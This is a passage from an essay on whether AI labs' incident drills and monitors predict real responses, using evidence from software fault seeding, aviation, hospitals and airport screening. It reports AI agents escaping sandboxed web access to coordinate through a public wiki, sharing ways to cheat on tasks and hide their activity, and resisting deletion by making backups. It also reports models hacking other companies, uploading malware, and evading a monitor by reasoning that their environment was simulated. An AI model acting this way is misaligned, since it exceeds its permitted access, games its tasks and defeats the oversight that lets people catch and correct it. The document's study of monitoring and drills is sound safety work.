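On September 4, Reuters revealed a separate incident that OpenAI had not made public and that did not involve a hacking test. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported that OpenAI agents had turned DseWiki, a German site for programmers, into a message board. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, sharing ways to cheat on their tasks and hide their activity. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes their task as some kind of web research benchmark, for which they were supposed to have only controlled access to the web.

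The agents first managed to write to the site on May 24, according to tbreak's summary of the researchers' findings. The wiki's human moderator noticed the posts nine days later and took them for spam. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator then spent six weeks of evenings deleting pages by hand while the agents created backups. The activity was easier to notice than to identify, since the moderator had no way of knowing what it was.

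It is not known how OpenAI found out. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said officials learned of the incident weeks before the story appeared and kept it quiet. The outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the web for rogue agents. They noticed that the activity had stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and took this as a sign that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI carried out a second real shutdown, and nobody outside the company knows how long it took.

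Four people told Reuters that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged any investigation, and said the wiki didn't belong in that report because it had nothing to do with Hugging Face. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. Nolan writes that the European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the EU's deadline. Later that month, OpenAI set out a voluntary disclosure process in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and published six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months.

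Late disclosure also makes it harder to check whether drills predict real responses. If a lab publishes only the events that outsiders have already noticed, any comparison with its drill scores will omit the events it handled quietly, whether well or badly. There may be many such events. Reuters later reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more sites, and one researcher warned that nobody knew the full extent.

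### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI's strongest claim about detecting future attacks is based on a replay of the July incident. The company says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is useful to know because a monitor that missed the attack even in hindsight would be of little use. The claim also suggests that the agents' written reasoning contained clear evidence of what they were doing.

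But for its retrospective reviews, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, "using the hindsight of our investigation". If the deployed system benefited from the same work, the replay is weak evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar attack. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the claim. A monitor that paged staff about every other evaluation would also have caught the Hugging Face attack, but staff would soon have learned to ignore its alerts.

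The next event may also be harder to detect from the model's reasoning. According to Nolan, OpenAI found that the chain of thought of Astra, a newer model, reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. Replay results also apply only if the monitor is running in the right place. OpenAI had such monitors before the incident, but they missed it because they weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI now requires them for all tool-using training and evaluation of its more capable models, which closes that particular gap.

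Even a perfect replay tests only whether the alert would fire, not how staff would respond. The page would have given OpenAI a little over a day's warning, perhaps more, which would have been enough if staff had reacted as they did on July 19. But the June 27 alert gave them two weeks' warning, and they let the run continue.

A better test would use events that played no part in building the monitor. If OpenAI had not already used the wiki activity to improve the monitor, it could run the unchanged August version on the agents behind that activity, mixed in with thousands of ordinary runs. Its analysts could then count the rogue agents the monitor caught and the false alarms it raised. To learn whether anyone would act on the alerts, OpenAI would have to send some to on-call staff who did not know it was a test.

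## What does a labelled, known injection measure?

A labelled injection measures the parts of a response that work the same way whether or not anybody believes the event is real, such as most sensors, pagers and shutdown tools. Recognising what a signal means and deciding to act on it depend on that belief, and OpenAI's response in June 2026 broke down at those two steps. A label makes both steps easy, and simple arithmetic shows how much this can raise a drill score.

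### Multiplying along the chain

The chance of a full response is a product. It is the chance that a signal appears, times the chance that someone recognises it once it has appeared, times the chance that someone then decides to act, times the chance that the stop works once someone has ordered it. Take an invented lab with these chances:

| Step | Real event | Labelled drill |
|---|---|---|
| A signal appears | 0.95 | 0.95 |
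| Someone recognises it | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Someone decides to act | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The stop works | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All four | about 26% | about 86% |

The label brings the two middle steps closer to certainty, though experiments on forewarning are needed to show how much it does so in practice. Both totals leave out the fifth step, verifying the stop, and including it could only lower them.

The drill score would also mislead the lab about what to fix. Suppose the lab spends a year on its shutdown tools and raises the last step from 0.90 to 0.99. Its drill score rises from 86% to 94%, but its chance of handling a real event rises only from 26% to 28%. If it had instead given on-call staff clear authority to halt a run, and this had raised the decision step from 0.50 to 0.75, its chance of handling a real event would have risen to 38%, while its drill score would have stayed at 86%.

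Each probability in the product depends on the kind of event as well as on the steps before it. Staff might recognise nine in ten blatant attacks but only three in ten subtle ones. A lab that has tested recognition only on blatant attacks can't use the 0.9 to estimate its chances against a subtle one.

The result also depends on where the planners insert the test event. The invented lab would pass the drill with the four-minute response nearly every time, because that drill skips or simplifies every step at which the lab might fail.

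### What a run of clean drills can prove

A lab that passes all twenty of its drills could still have a true failure rate as high as about 14%. At that rate, it would have about a 5% chance (0.86^20) of passing all twenty, so the passes don't rule that rate out at the usual 95% confidence level. For longer runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of drills. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 drills without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

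Few labs will hold that many full drills. OpenAI promised early on to hold at least one a year, and five annual drills without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. The invented lab has a 46% chance of passing five labelled drills in a row, but only about a one in 900 chance of handling five real events in a row.

These limits also assume that the drills are independent and that the lab stays the same. Twenty runs of one scenario with the same night shift provide much less evidence than twenty independent tests. Five annual drills would span several generations of models and probably substantial staff turnover, so the early results would describe the lab as it was before those changes. The 14% limit applies only to events like those in the drills. Twenty successful responses to a fake theft of model weights put no limit on the failure rate when the lab's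 own agent attacks another company.

### Estimating what nobody has found

A lab would also like to know how many real incidents it has missed. Software engineers approach a similar problem with error seeding, which Harlan Mills set out in a 1972 IBM report. As the magazine article *Software Quality* describes it, one member of a test team plants a known number of faults in a program, and the others look for as many faults as they can. The share of planted faults they find estimates the share of real faults they find.

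If the team finds 16 of 20 planted faults, it has found 80% of them. If it also finds 8 real faults, those should be about 80% of the real total, which gives an estimate of 10 real faults, with 2 still hidden. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a set of university notes, gives a larger example in which 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real faults are found. The program should then have started with about 300 real faults, so about 81 remain.

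The method resembles the way biologists estimate fish populations by tagging some fish, releasing them and counting the tagged ones in the next catch. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) treats it as that kind of sampling and shows how to calculate correct confidence limits. The limits are wide when the numbers are small. Finding 16 of 20 planted faults is compatible with a true detection rate from about 56% to 94%, which would put the number of real faults between 8 and 14, even before allowing for chance in how many real ones the team found.

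A worse problem is that planted and real faults may not be equally easy to find. If real faults are half as easy to find, the team has found only 40% of them, so the program started with 20 and 12 are still hidden. The team would find 16 planted faults and 8 real ones whether or not the real ones were harder to find. Planting more faults would not settle this, because the team needs the ratio between the two detection rates, which has to come from another source.

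A lab could use the method on its own monitoring by planting 20 fake incidents in a quarter's logs and comparing how many its staff catch with how many real incidents they find. If the fake incidents were labelled, staff would probably catch all 20. If they had also found 8 real incidents, the formula would give a total of 8, with none missed. Labels that make the planted incidents easier to catch therefore make the lab more confident that it has missed no real ones.

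Anthropic came close to running this test with real incidents instead of planted ones. Its September 2026 assessment of its models' break-ins added a fourth case to the three it had disclosed in July. The fourth was the earliest, from January 2026, and the company's first search had missed it. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. The scan found all four known incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The scan's designers also knew what those four looked like, and an unknown fifth might look different.

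### Do artificial faults stand in for real ones?

Software testing researchers have measured how well planted faults represent real ones, mostly using mutants. A mutant is a copy of a program that a tool has changed in one small way, such as by deleting a statement or swapping a plus sign for a minus. According to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), Daran and Thévenod-Fosse made the first comparison and found that mutants and real faults produced quite similar errors and failures.

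In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) added a third group, faults that people had written by hand. For each of eight programs, they drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests and recorded the share of faults each set caught. One program, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 real faults that engineers had corrected during testing and use. The average set caught 75% of Space's mutants and 77% of its real faults.

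The other seven programs had only handmade faults, which ten experienced engineers had tried to make as realistic as possible. In every program, the test sets caught a smaller share of these faults than of the mutants. The gap ranged from 6 to 34 percentage points and averaged 22. So the mutants looked about as hard to find as real faults, and the handmade faults looked harder.

The selection of the handmade faults probably explains much of this. The researchers who first assembled them threw out about 38% of the candidates for being too easy to detect and another 18% for being too hard. A drill planner also filters test events, choosing hard ones to find weaknesses or easy ones to get a good result for the board.

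Only one program in the experiment, Space, had real faults, and Andrews and colleagues called for others to repeat the experiment. Individual test sets caught between 65% and 82% of the mutants in Space, but between 53% and 97% of its real faults. Some of that wider spread is noise, because there were only 38 real faults. In drill terms, the matching averages indicate a small realism gap, but predictive validity is unknown because the averages don't show whether the test sets that did best on mutants also did best on real faults.

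Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, studied that second question using 357 real faults from five open-source programs totalling 321,000 lines of code. Test sets that caught more mutants tended to catch more real faults, regardless of how much of the code the tests ran, but they also found some inherent limitations in the method. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, used almost 15 million mutants and examined fixes for past high-priority faults. They concluded that running a mutation tool on the changes that introduced those faults would have revealed gaps in the tests, and that closing those gaps could have prevented the faults.

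*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports a less favourable result from Papadakis and colleagues. Across a large collection of faults, they found that the correlation became weak once they controlled for the number of tests. A larger set of tests catches more faults of every kind, so a high score on mutants may mostly reflect the number of tests.

Comparisons between labs could go wrong in the same way. A lab with 200 security staff will probably do better than a lab with 10, both in drills and in real attacks. Drill scores would then seem to predict real performance across the industry, even if they added no information beyond headcount. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* contains a partial remedy, which is to compare two runs of the same tests, because the size of the test set can't explain a difference between them. A lab could similarly compare its own drill scores before and after a change in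 procedure, with staffing held steady.

I think the software evidence, taken together, supports a modest conclusion.

 

Artificial faults can substitute for real ones when a mechanical rule produces them and somebody has checked them against real cases. Faults that look realistic to an expert have been less reliable substitutes, and most drill scenarios are of this kind.

### The DARPA intrusion tests

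Planted attacks pose a further problem when the surrounding activity is also artificial. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of an attacker, in tests funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Privacy concerns make real network traffic hard to release, so the laboratory modelled how users behave, generated traffic meant to resemble that of a single Air Force base, and recorded it together with a range of attacks.

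In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh called the project a monumental undertaking but argued that some of its methods were questionable and may have biased the results. One complaint was that the evaluators had published relatively little about how they validated their test data. Without those details, outsiders could not tell whether a system that did well on the generated traffic would do well on a real network.

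Artificial data can distort both a detector's detection rate and its false alarm rate. If every planted attack comes from the same machine, a detector can score well by recognizing the machine rather than the attacks. Real networks are full of broken software and people doing odd things for good reasons, so a detector that raises few false alarms on tidy generated traffic may raise them constantly on a real network. An AI lab would have both problems if it planted scripted incidents, all from one new account, in a quiet test cluster.

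### AI monitors on planted and real incidents

Monitoring software can't be warned about a drill, but a synthetic incident may have features that make it easier to detect than a real one, which has much the same effect as a label. Work from 2026 gives some indication of this problem.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector for actions by computer-using agents that depart from what the user wanted. Harmful accidents were too rare to collect in bulk, so the researchers had a language model choose an unintended goal from 13 templates, such as deleting a file, and spliced the resulting actions into ordinary runs. With the language model that gave the most accurate results, the detector caught 76.8% of the unwanted actions in the collection, which also included actions that agents took because they followed an attacker's instructions. Because that figure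 covers the whole collection, it can't show whether the spliced-in accidents were easier to catch than accidents that happen on their own.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) describes monitors that researchers developed entirely on synthetic examples of scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own goal. The monitors learned to detect scheming, but further tuning soon stopped helping. The examples may have been too narrow, or the monitors may have learned superficial features of the examples instead of signs of scheming. There may also be a limit to how well monitors can perform without access to a model's internal workings, since performance levelled off similarly with two different ways of generating examples.

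Anthropic has published results on both kinds of incident for a monitor in daily use. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic compared an early version of the monitor on its internal traffic with an updated version that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict:

| What the monitor read | Early version flagged | Updated version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
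| Transcripts from an internal red-team exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts with reckless or risky behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Ordinary monitored traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The update raised the synthetic score to 100%, but the monitor no longer detected one of the real cases. A change in one transcript is weak evidence, and 5 of 7 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 29% to 96%. But a lab with only the synthetic results would have concluded that its monitor now caught everything.

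Anthropic also ran a small version of Mills's experiment on the next stage of the system, a filter that discards 95% of the monitor's flags and passes about 30 summaries a week to a researcher. Staff planted the five red-team transcripts in a day's traffic, and the filter let four of them through. In real use, the system alerted researchers to several of the most important dangerous actions. However, the filter discarded the monitor's flags for two incidents in which the model Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, probably because Anthropic had designed the filter to focus on more dangerous behaviour. The test did not reveal this weakness because none of the planted transcripts showed that sort of accident.

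The same monitoring did not cover most evaluations, and the break-ins all happened during evaluations. The chance of a signal from this system was therefore close to zero for those events, whatever it scored on planted transcripts. To estimate the first number in the chain, a lab has to multiply the monitor's detection rate by the share of relevant activity that the monitor reads.

In September, Anthropic replayed three of the break-ins through a later version of the monitor. It flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during the attack on a real company, but only about 1% of the actions of Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded malware to the Python registry. These rates are per action, so they aren't directly comparable with the April figures, which are per transcript. Anthropic thought the monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written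 in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor assessed its actions as if this were true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, the flag rate rose to about 50%.

A planner would have had to imagine that situation to plant it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Its newer blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but the company built them after the incidents, so that result has the same weakness as OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack.

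A lab can also test its detection without planting events, by comparing two separate searches for the same real ones. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents had flagged every interaction that employees reported through other channels, and had found further cases. Real events are a better test than synthetic ones, but employees tend to report conspicuous behaviour, which is also the easiest for a monitor to catch. Even perfect agreement between the two searches would show nothing about quiet events that both missed.

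Reviewers can dismiss a warning even when it is correct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A reviewer who knew that a warning was part of a drill would be very unlikely to dismiss it.

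### Where labelled injections are useful

Labelled injections are a good way to test equipment and contact lists. A planted alert can show that a sensor is running, that the pager reaches somebody, and that the phone numbers in the plan still work. If the drill goes as far as a real shutdown, it can also test the shutdown tools, although it is harder to test whether they reach every copy of a model.

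A failure in a labelled drill deserves more attention than a pass. If staff who know about the test and want to do well still can't reach anyone with the authority to halt a training run, they are unlikely to manage it during an attack. The labelled score is therefore a rough upper limit on real performance, so a lab that completes only half of its labelled drills can't expect to stop more than about half of comparable real events, however good its judgement. The main exception is a drill that staff neglected because they knew it wasn't real, which planners can usually find out by asking them.

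A labelled drill does not test the staff's judgement. Two labs with the invented lab's sensors and shutdown tools would both pass 86% of their labelled drills, even if one lab's staff would always halt a dangerous run and the other's never would.

Labelled tests also take so little effort that a lab can repeat them often, which largely solves the problem of small samples. A lab could send an automatic test alert every night from the sensor to the on-call engineer's phone, and the engineer would only have to press a button. A year without a failure would put the failure rate of that path below 1%, and if an alert went missing, the lab could start looking for the fault the next morning.

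## How much better do people do when they know it is a test?

In several fields, people do worse on a problem when nobody has warned them that it is a test. The clearest figures come from mammography, where radiologists missed 30% of planted cancers in their ordinary work and 12% of the same cancers in a test session. Most other comparisons also found worse performance without a warning, but they are harder to interpret because the warned and unwarned tests differed in other ways too.

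A warning can raise a score in three ways. People pay closer attention. They may already know the right answer, because somebody showed them the plan or the drills always go the same way. They may also be more willing to take a disruptive step, such as halting a training run, because in a drill it has few consequences. A lab needs to know which of these is raising its scores. For instance, hiding the date of a drill doesn't help if staff have already guessed the scenario.

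### Drug tests in disguise

American drug-testing laboratories provided an early comparison. In an open test, a laboratory knows that a sample is a test but not which drug it contains. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the roughly 350 laboratories in one voluntary programme usually got 90% to 95% of open tests right. In another programme, 465 laboratories were 94.9% accurate.

Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in *Crisis in Drug Testing*, tried the same thing without the label. They prepared urine samples and had methadone clinics submit them as ordinary patients' samples to 13 laboratories, which together served 262 clinics. The error rates varied enormously between laboratories:

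| Drug | Missed when present, best to worst laboratory | Reported when absent, best to worst laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Barbiturates | 11% to 94% | 0% to 6% |
| Amphetamines | 19% to 100% | 0% to 37% |
| Methadone | 0% to 33% | 0% to 66% |
| Cocaine | 0% to 100% | 0% to 6% |
| Codeine | 0% to 100% | 0% to 7% |
| Morphine | 5% to 100% | 0% to 10% |

Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories take more care with samples they know are tests. That is probably right, since the open tests did not reveal the drug and so gave little help beyond a reason to look hard. But the difference between the open and blind results does not measure the size of the effect. The open programmes were voluntary, and only about half of the country's drug-screening laboratories had enrolled. The laboratories in the blind study also often failed to detect drugs at the concentrations their contracts specified,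 and their methods may have been as much the reason as their lack of care.

A blind test also works only if people don't recognise it as a test, and an organiser can measure how often they do. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center slipped made-up evidence into its analysts' casework. Between 2015 and 2018, its quality staff submitted 973 such samples. Analysts completed 901 of them and identified 51 as tests, or about one in eighteen. They may have suspected others without saying so.

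### Pilots who know what is coming

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, usually in a form they have seen before. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator on emergencies from their required training. According to the press release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies came in the usual form. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. Geven attributed this to standard drills, which let pilots practise responding to an emergency but not recognising one, a skill they also have to learn.

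The experiment made the emergencies both less expected and less familiar. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) came closer to isolating surprise. Twenty airline pilots went through the same aerodynamic stall twice in a simulator. One time, they knew the stall would happen as they crossed a landmark. The other time, the researchers led them to expect an exercise on spatial disorientation and asked them to rate their motion sickness just as the stall began. Half of the pilots had the surprise stall first.

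The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, even though they had practised stall recoveries earlier in the same session. They knew the procedure, so the difference must come from recognising the stall and recalling what to do in time. Some of it may be distraction, because the sickness scale drew their eyes away from the instruments. But these pilots always knew they were in a simulator and that something might go wrong. Staff at a lab that announces a drill for Tuesday but keeps the scenario secret are in roughly the same position, and a real emergency would probably be harder for them.

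Varied practice can narrow the gap. In a later simulator experiment, ten airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a mixed order, knowing only that something would fail. Ten others practised the same kinds of failure in repetitive blocks and knew what to expect each time. All twenty then took a surprise test that combined the two failures in a new way on a flight from a different airport. Nine pilots from the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two from the predictable group. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

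During practice, the pilots in the varied group had been slower to identify what had failed, so anyone judging by those times would have picked the wrong group as better prepared. The practice scores had negative predictive validity across the groups, because the easier practice produced both faster times and worse landings. A lab that makes its drills harder to predict should therefore expect its scores to fall at first, which would not necessarily mean that staff are getting worse.

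The benefit of varied practice did not extend to an unrelated surprise, a faulty airspeed reading, which both groups handled about equally well. The practice had taught the pilots more about engines and rudders but had not made them better at handling surprises in general. The experiment was also small, with only ten pilots in each group, and it tested them soon after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the advantage lasts.

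### Mystery patients

Hospitals have run the largest set of no-notice drills in this literature. In a mystery patient drill, an actor walks into a hospital or clinic and describes the symptoms of a dangerous infectious disease, and only a few staff members know it is a drill. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) reports on 95 such drills in 49 New York City emergency departments. The actors reported a fever, recent travel, and either a rash suggesting measles or breathing trouble suggesting MERS, a severe respiratory virus. A hospital passed if staff masked and isolated the patient.

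The 49 hospitals passed 78% of the drills, but 19 of them failed at least once. The median time from entry was 1.5 minutes to masking and 8.5 minutes to isolation, and the slowest isolation took 57 minutes. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 88% of drills when they asked about recent travel, but in only 21% when they didn't. Some staff who asked were unsure whether a trip to Europe counted as a risk.

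These figures show how hospitals perform with little warning, but not how much better they would do if staff knew about the drill in advance, because nobody ran the same drills that way. *Clean Slate* (McAlinn, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes a drill and a real case at Denver Health. In March 2025, staff in the children's emergency department had a mock patient with fever, rash and cough in an isolation room within nine minutes. In April, an infant with measles spent 62 minutes in the same department's waiting room. Public health officials had to notify 149 people of possible exposure, although none appears to have caught the disease.

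That is a realism gap of 53 minutes, from a single case. It arose because the hospital's record system raises an alert for patients with fever and rash, and the infant had no fever at triage, so no alert appeared. Whether staff expected a test had little to do with it. Even if staff had believed an actor was a real patient, an actor who reported a fever would have set off the alert and hidden the same weakness. McAlinn and colleagues recommend more no-notice drills, but to catch this fault a drill would also need a patient whose symptoms don't match the alert.

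Results in newer drills also depended on the scenario. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) covered 73 drills between January and June 2026, mostly in New York. The actors played patients who had bird flu symptoms after contact with a sick duck in Central Park and hadn't travelled. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 60% of drills. They asked about travel on arrival in 80%, but about contact with sick or dead animals in only 10%. Staff recognised the risk of bird flu in 45 of 71 drills, even though the actors were instructed to mention the duck to the clinician if nobody asked. The lower pass rate suggests that staff had prepared for diseases brought in by travellers. It doesn't show that hospitals got worse, because this group also included outpatient clinics and urgent care centres.

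The times in these drills look better than they should because they leave out the failures. Kyaw and colleagues report a median of 11 minutes to isolation, but that covers only the 52 of 73 patients whom staff isolated at all. Staff isolated 25 of the 73, about a third, within the ten-minute target. A lab that reports its median time to stop a model should also report how often nobody stopped it.

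Kyaw and colleagues also acknowledge that staff may have found out about a drill in advance or realised during it that it was a drill. They had encouraged facilities to train their staff, and gave each facility's coordinator a page on bird flu before the drill. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) describes an earlier series of 50 drills at 41 New York community clinics. Each clinic chose its scenario in advance, and staff received instructions beforehand to follow their infection control procedures. Under those conditions, clinics screened 49 of the 50 patients.

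About 95% of the 132 participants who gave feedback to Ali and Williams agreed that the drill was plausible and realistic. That is encouraging, but the respondents may have included people who helped to run the drills, and someone can find a drill realistic even if they recognise at once that it is a drill. It would have been more useful to ask each person when, if ever, they began to suspect a test.

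### Rare events and planted threats

During a drill, staff can also be nearly certain that something will happen, while on an ordinary night almost every alert is harmless. Psychologists have studied how this kind of difference affects visual searches. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

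People may miss even rarer targets more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Professionals show the same pattern. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of an urban hospital over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic. Six radiologists then reviewed all 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The images were the same, so the difference can't come from harder cases. It could come from knowing that this was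 a test, from the higher share of cancers, or from both. An announced drill also changes both. The gap in recognition was 18 percentage points (88% against 70%), compared with the 60 points assumed for the invented lab (86% against 26% for a full response).

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss rare targets. They distinguished sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before reporting one. When targets were rare, sensitivity hardly changed, but people needed much more evidence. The criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but selective publication may have inflated this figure, because smaller studies reported larger shifts.

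This distinction matters to a lab because better sensors or sharper engineers may not solve the problem. An engineer may see the evidence clearly and still require more of it before calling an alert serious. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. On-call engineers get much the same feedback, because they investigate many alerts and nearly always find a harmless cause.

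The 1985 drug-testing results may show some of the same effect. The laboratories missed methadone less often than any other drug, but the worst of them also reported it in 66% of the samples that contained none. Most patients at a methadone clinic have methadone in their urine, so a laboratory that expected to find it would rarely miss it but would often report it when it was absent.

Airports try to counter the rarity of real threats by planting fake ones. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real traveller's bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system tells screeners the image was fake as soon as they detect it. Screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take extra training. The image is a blind injection because screeners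 can't be sure it is fake when they respond, although they may recognise one that looks pasted in.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets improve detection of real ones. Students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Extra displays were mixed in that always contained a target and revealed it afterwards. In one experiment, detection of the real targets rose from 68% to 76%. In another, students searched for both a T and an O, and some saw only one of these letters in the planted displays. Those students got better at finding that letter but not the other. A lab that plants only fake thefts of model weights should therefore not expect its staff to get better at noticing an agent that has left its sandbox.

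Other results are less favourable. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases improved sensitivity no more than having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets worked, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their students were looking for plain letters.

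Planting more threats also affects the measurement. If a lab has one real incident in a quarter and plants 20 fake ones, its staff will get used to incidents being common. They should then detect a larger share of incidents than they would have without the test, at least among those that resemble the planted ones. Their detection rate could fall back to its old level when the planting stops, so the score describes the lab only while the programme continues.

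Covert tests of airport security have produced much worse results than a monthly standard would suggest. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. But the investigators chose how to hide the items, and some of the failures involved body searches instead of X-rays. Without the same screeners' scores on projected images, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the type of test. Threat Image Projection also covers only the early part of a response, because the screener presses a button, learns that the threat is fake, and never has to close a checkpoint full of travellers.

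### The leaked plans at Y-12

Advance knowledge of a test can make its results almost worthless. The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores highly enriched uranium for the American nuclear weapons programme. In June 2003, its guards defeated all four mock attacks in a test, although computer simulations had predicted they would lose at least two. The US Energy Department's inspector general reported in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) that two of the guards had seen the simulations of all four attacks shortly beforehand. The inspector general considered the results tainted and unreliable.

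Current and former guards told the inspectors that such things had gone on since the mid-1980s. They said that guards sometimes knew in advance which building and wall the attackers would target, that managers had replaced weaker guards with stronger ones on the day, and that staff had parked trucks where they would obstruct the attackers. They also said that some guards had disabled the laser sensors that recorded hits on them. An AI lab could do milder versions of this without intending to cheat, for instance by scheduling a drill when its best incident commander happens to be on duty.

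In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building that held the uranium. They painted slogans on it and hammered at the wall before a guard confronted them. The inspector general found broken security cameras, equipment that produced frequent false alarms, and guards who had heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance. Weeks later, inspectors found a copy of a written security test for the guards, with answers, in a patrol car.

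Nothing shows that the leaked plans of 2003 caused the failures of 2012, which came nine years later. The mock attacks mainly tested whether guards could win a fight, and the activists in 2012 didn't fight. Even a fair win in 2003 would have been little evidence that a guard would investigate an odd noise on a night of repeated false alarms. The guards' mistake resembles the one at OpenAI in June 2026. In both cases, people noticed something real, accepted a readily available innocent explanation, and let it continue.

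### Which effect fits an on-call team?

The studies cover attention and prior knowledge fairly well. They have much less to say about willingness to take a costly step:

| Comparison | Closer attention | Knowledge of the answer | Costly step made easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug laboratories | Probably the main effect | Only that the sample was a test | Hardly, since reporting a drug costs a laboratory little |
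| Airline pilots | Yes | Yes, including what would happen and when | No, since recovering from a stall is never the expensive option |
| Mammograms | Yes | Partly, since half of the test cases had cancer | Partly, since a false alarm in the test session worried no patient |
| Y-12 mock attacks | Yes | Yes, in detail | No |

OpenAI's June response points to the effect with the least evidence, because the on-call staff traced the alert to its source and still let the run continue. Closer attention might have changed how serious the activity looked to them, but OpenAI would still have lost as much by stopping the run.

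A simple rule shows why a drill makes this decision so much easier. Suppose an engineer compares the expected harm of ignoring an alert with the expected cost of a needless stop. Stopping makes sense if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the alert is serious, H is the harm that a stop would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping for nothing. If p is 2% and a needless halt costs $500,000, the engineer should stop the run only if the harm would exceed $24.5 million. In a labelled drill with a simulated shutdown, p is close to 1 and C is close to zero, so almost any engineer would stop the run.

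Under this rule, reluctance can also be correct. When serious events are rare, an engineer should ask for more evidence, as the people in the visual searches did. The engineer makes a mistake when they underestimate H or count colleagues' anger as part of C. A cheaper response helps in either case. If the engineer can order a half-hour pause that costs $10,000, the same 2% chance justifies it for any harm above $490,000. OpenAI's automatic pause for unresolved alerts lowers the cost of acting in this way, and the engineer doesn't have to make the decision.

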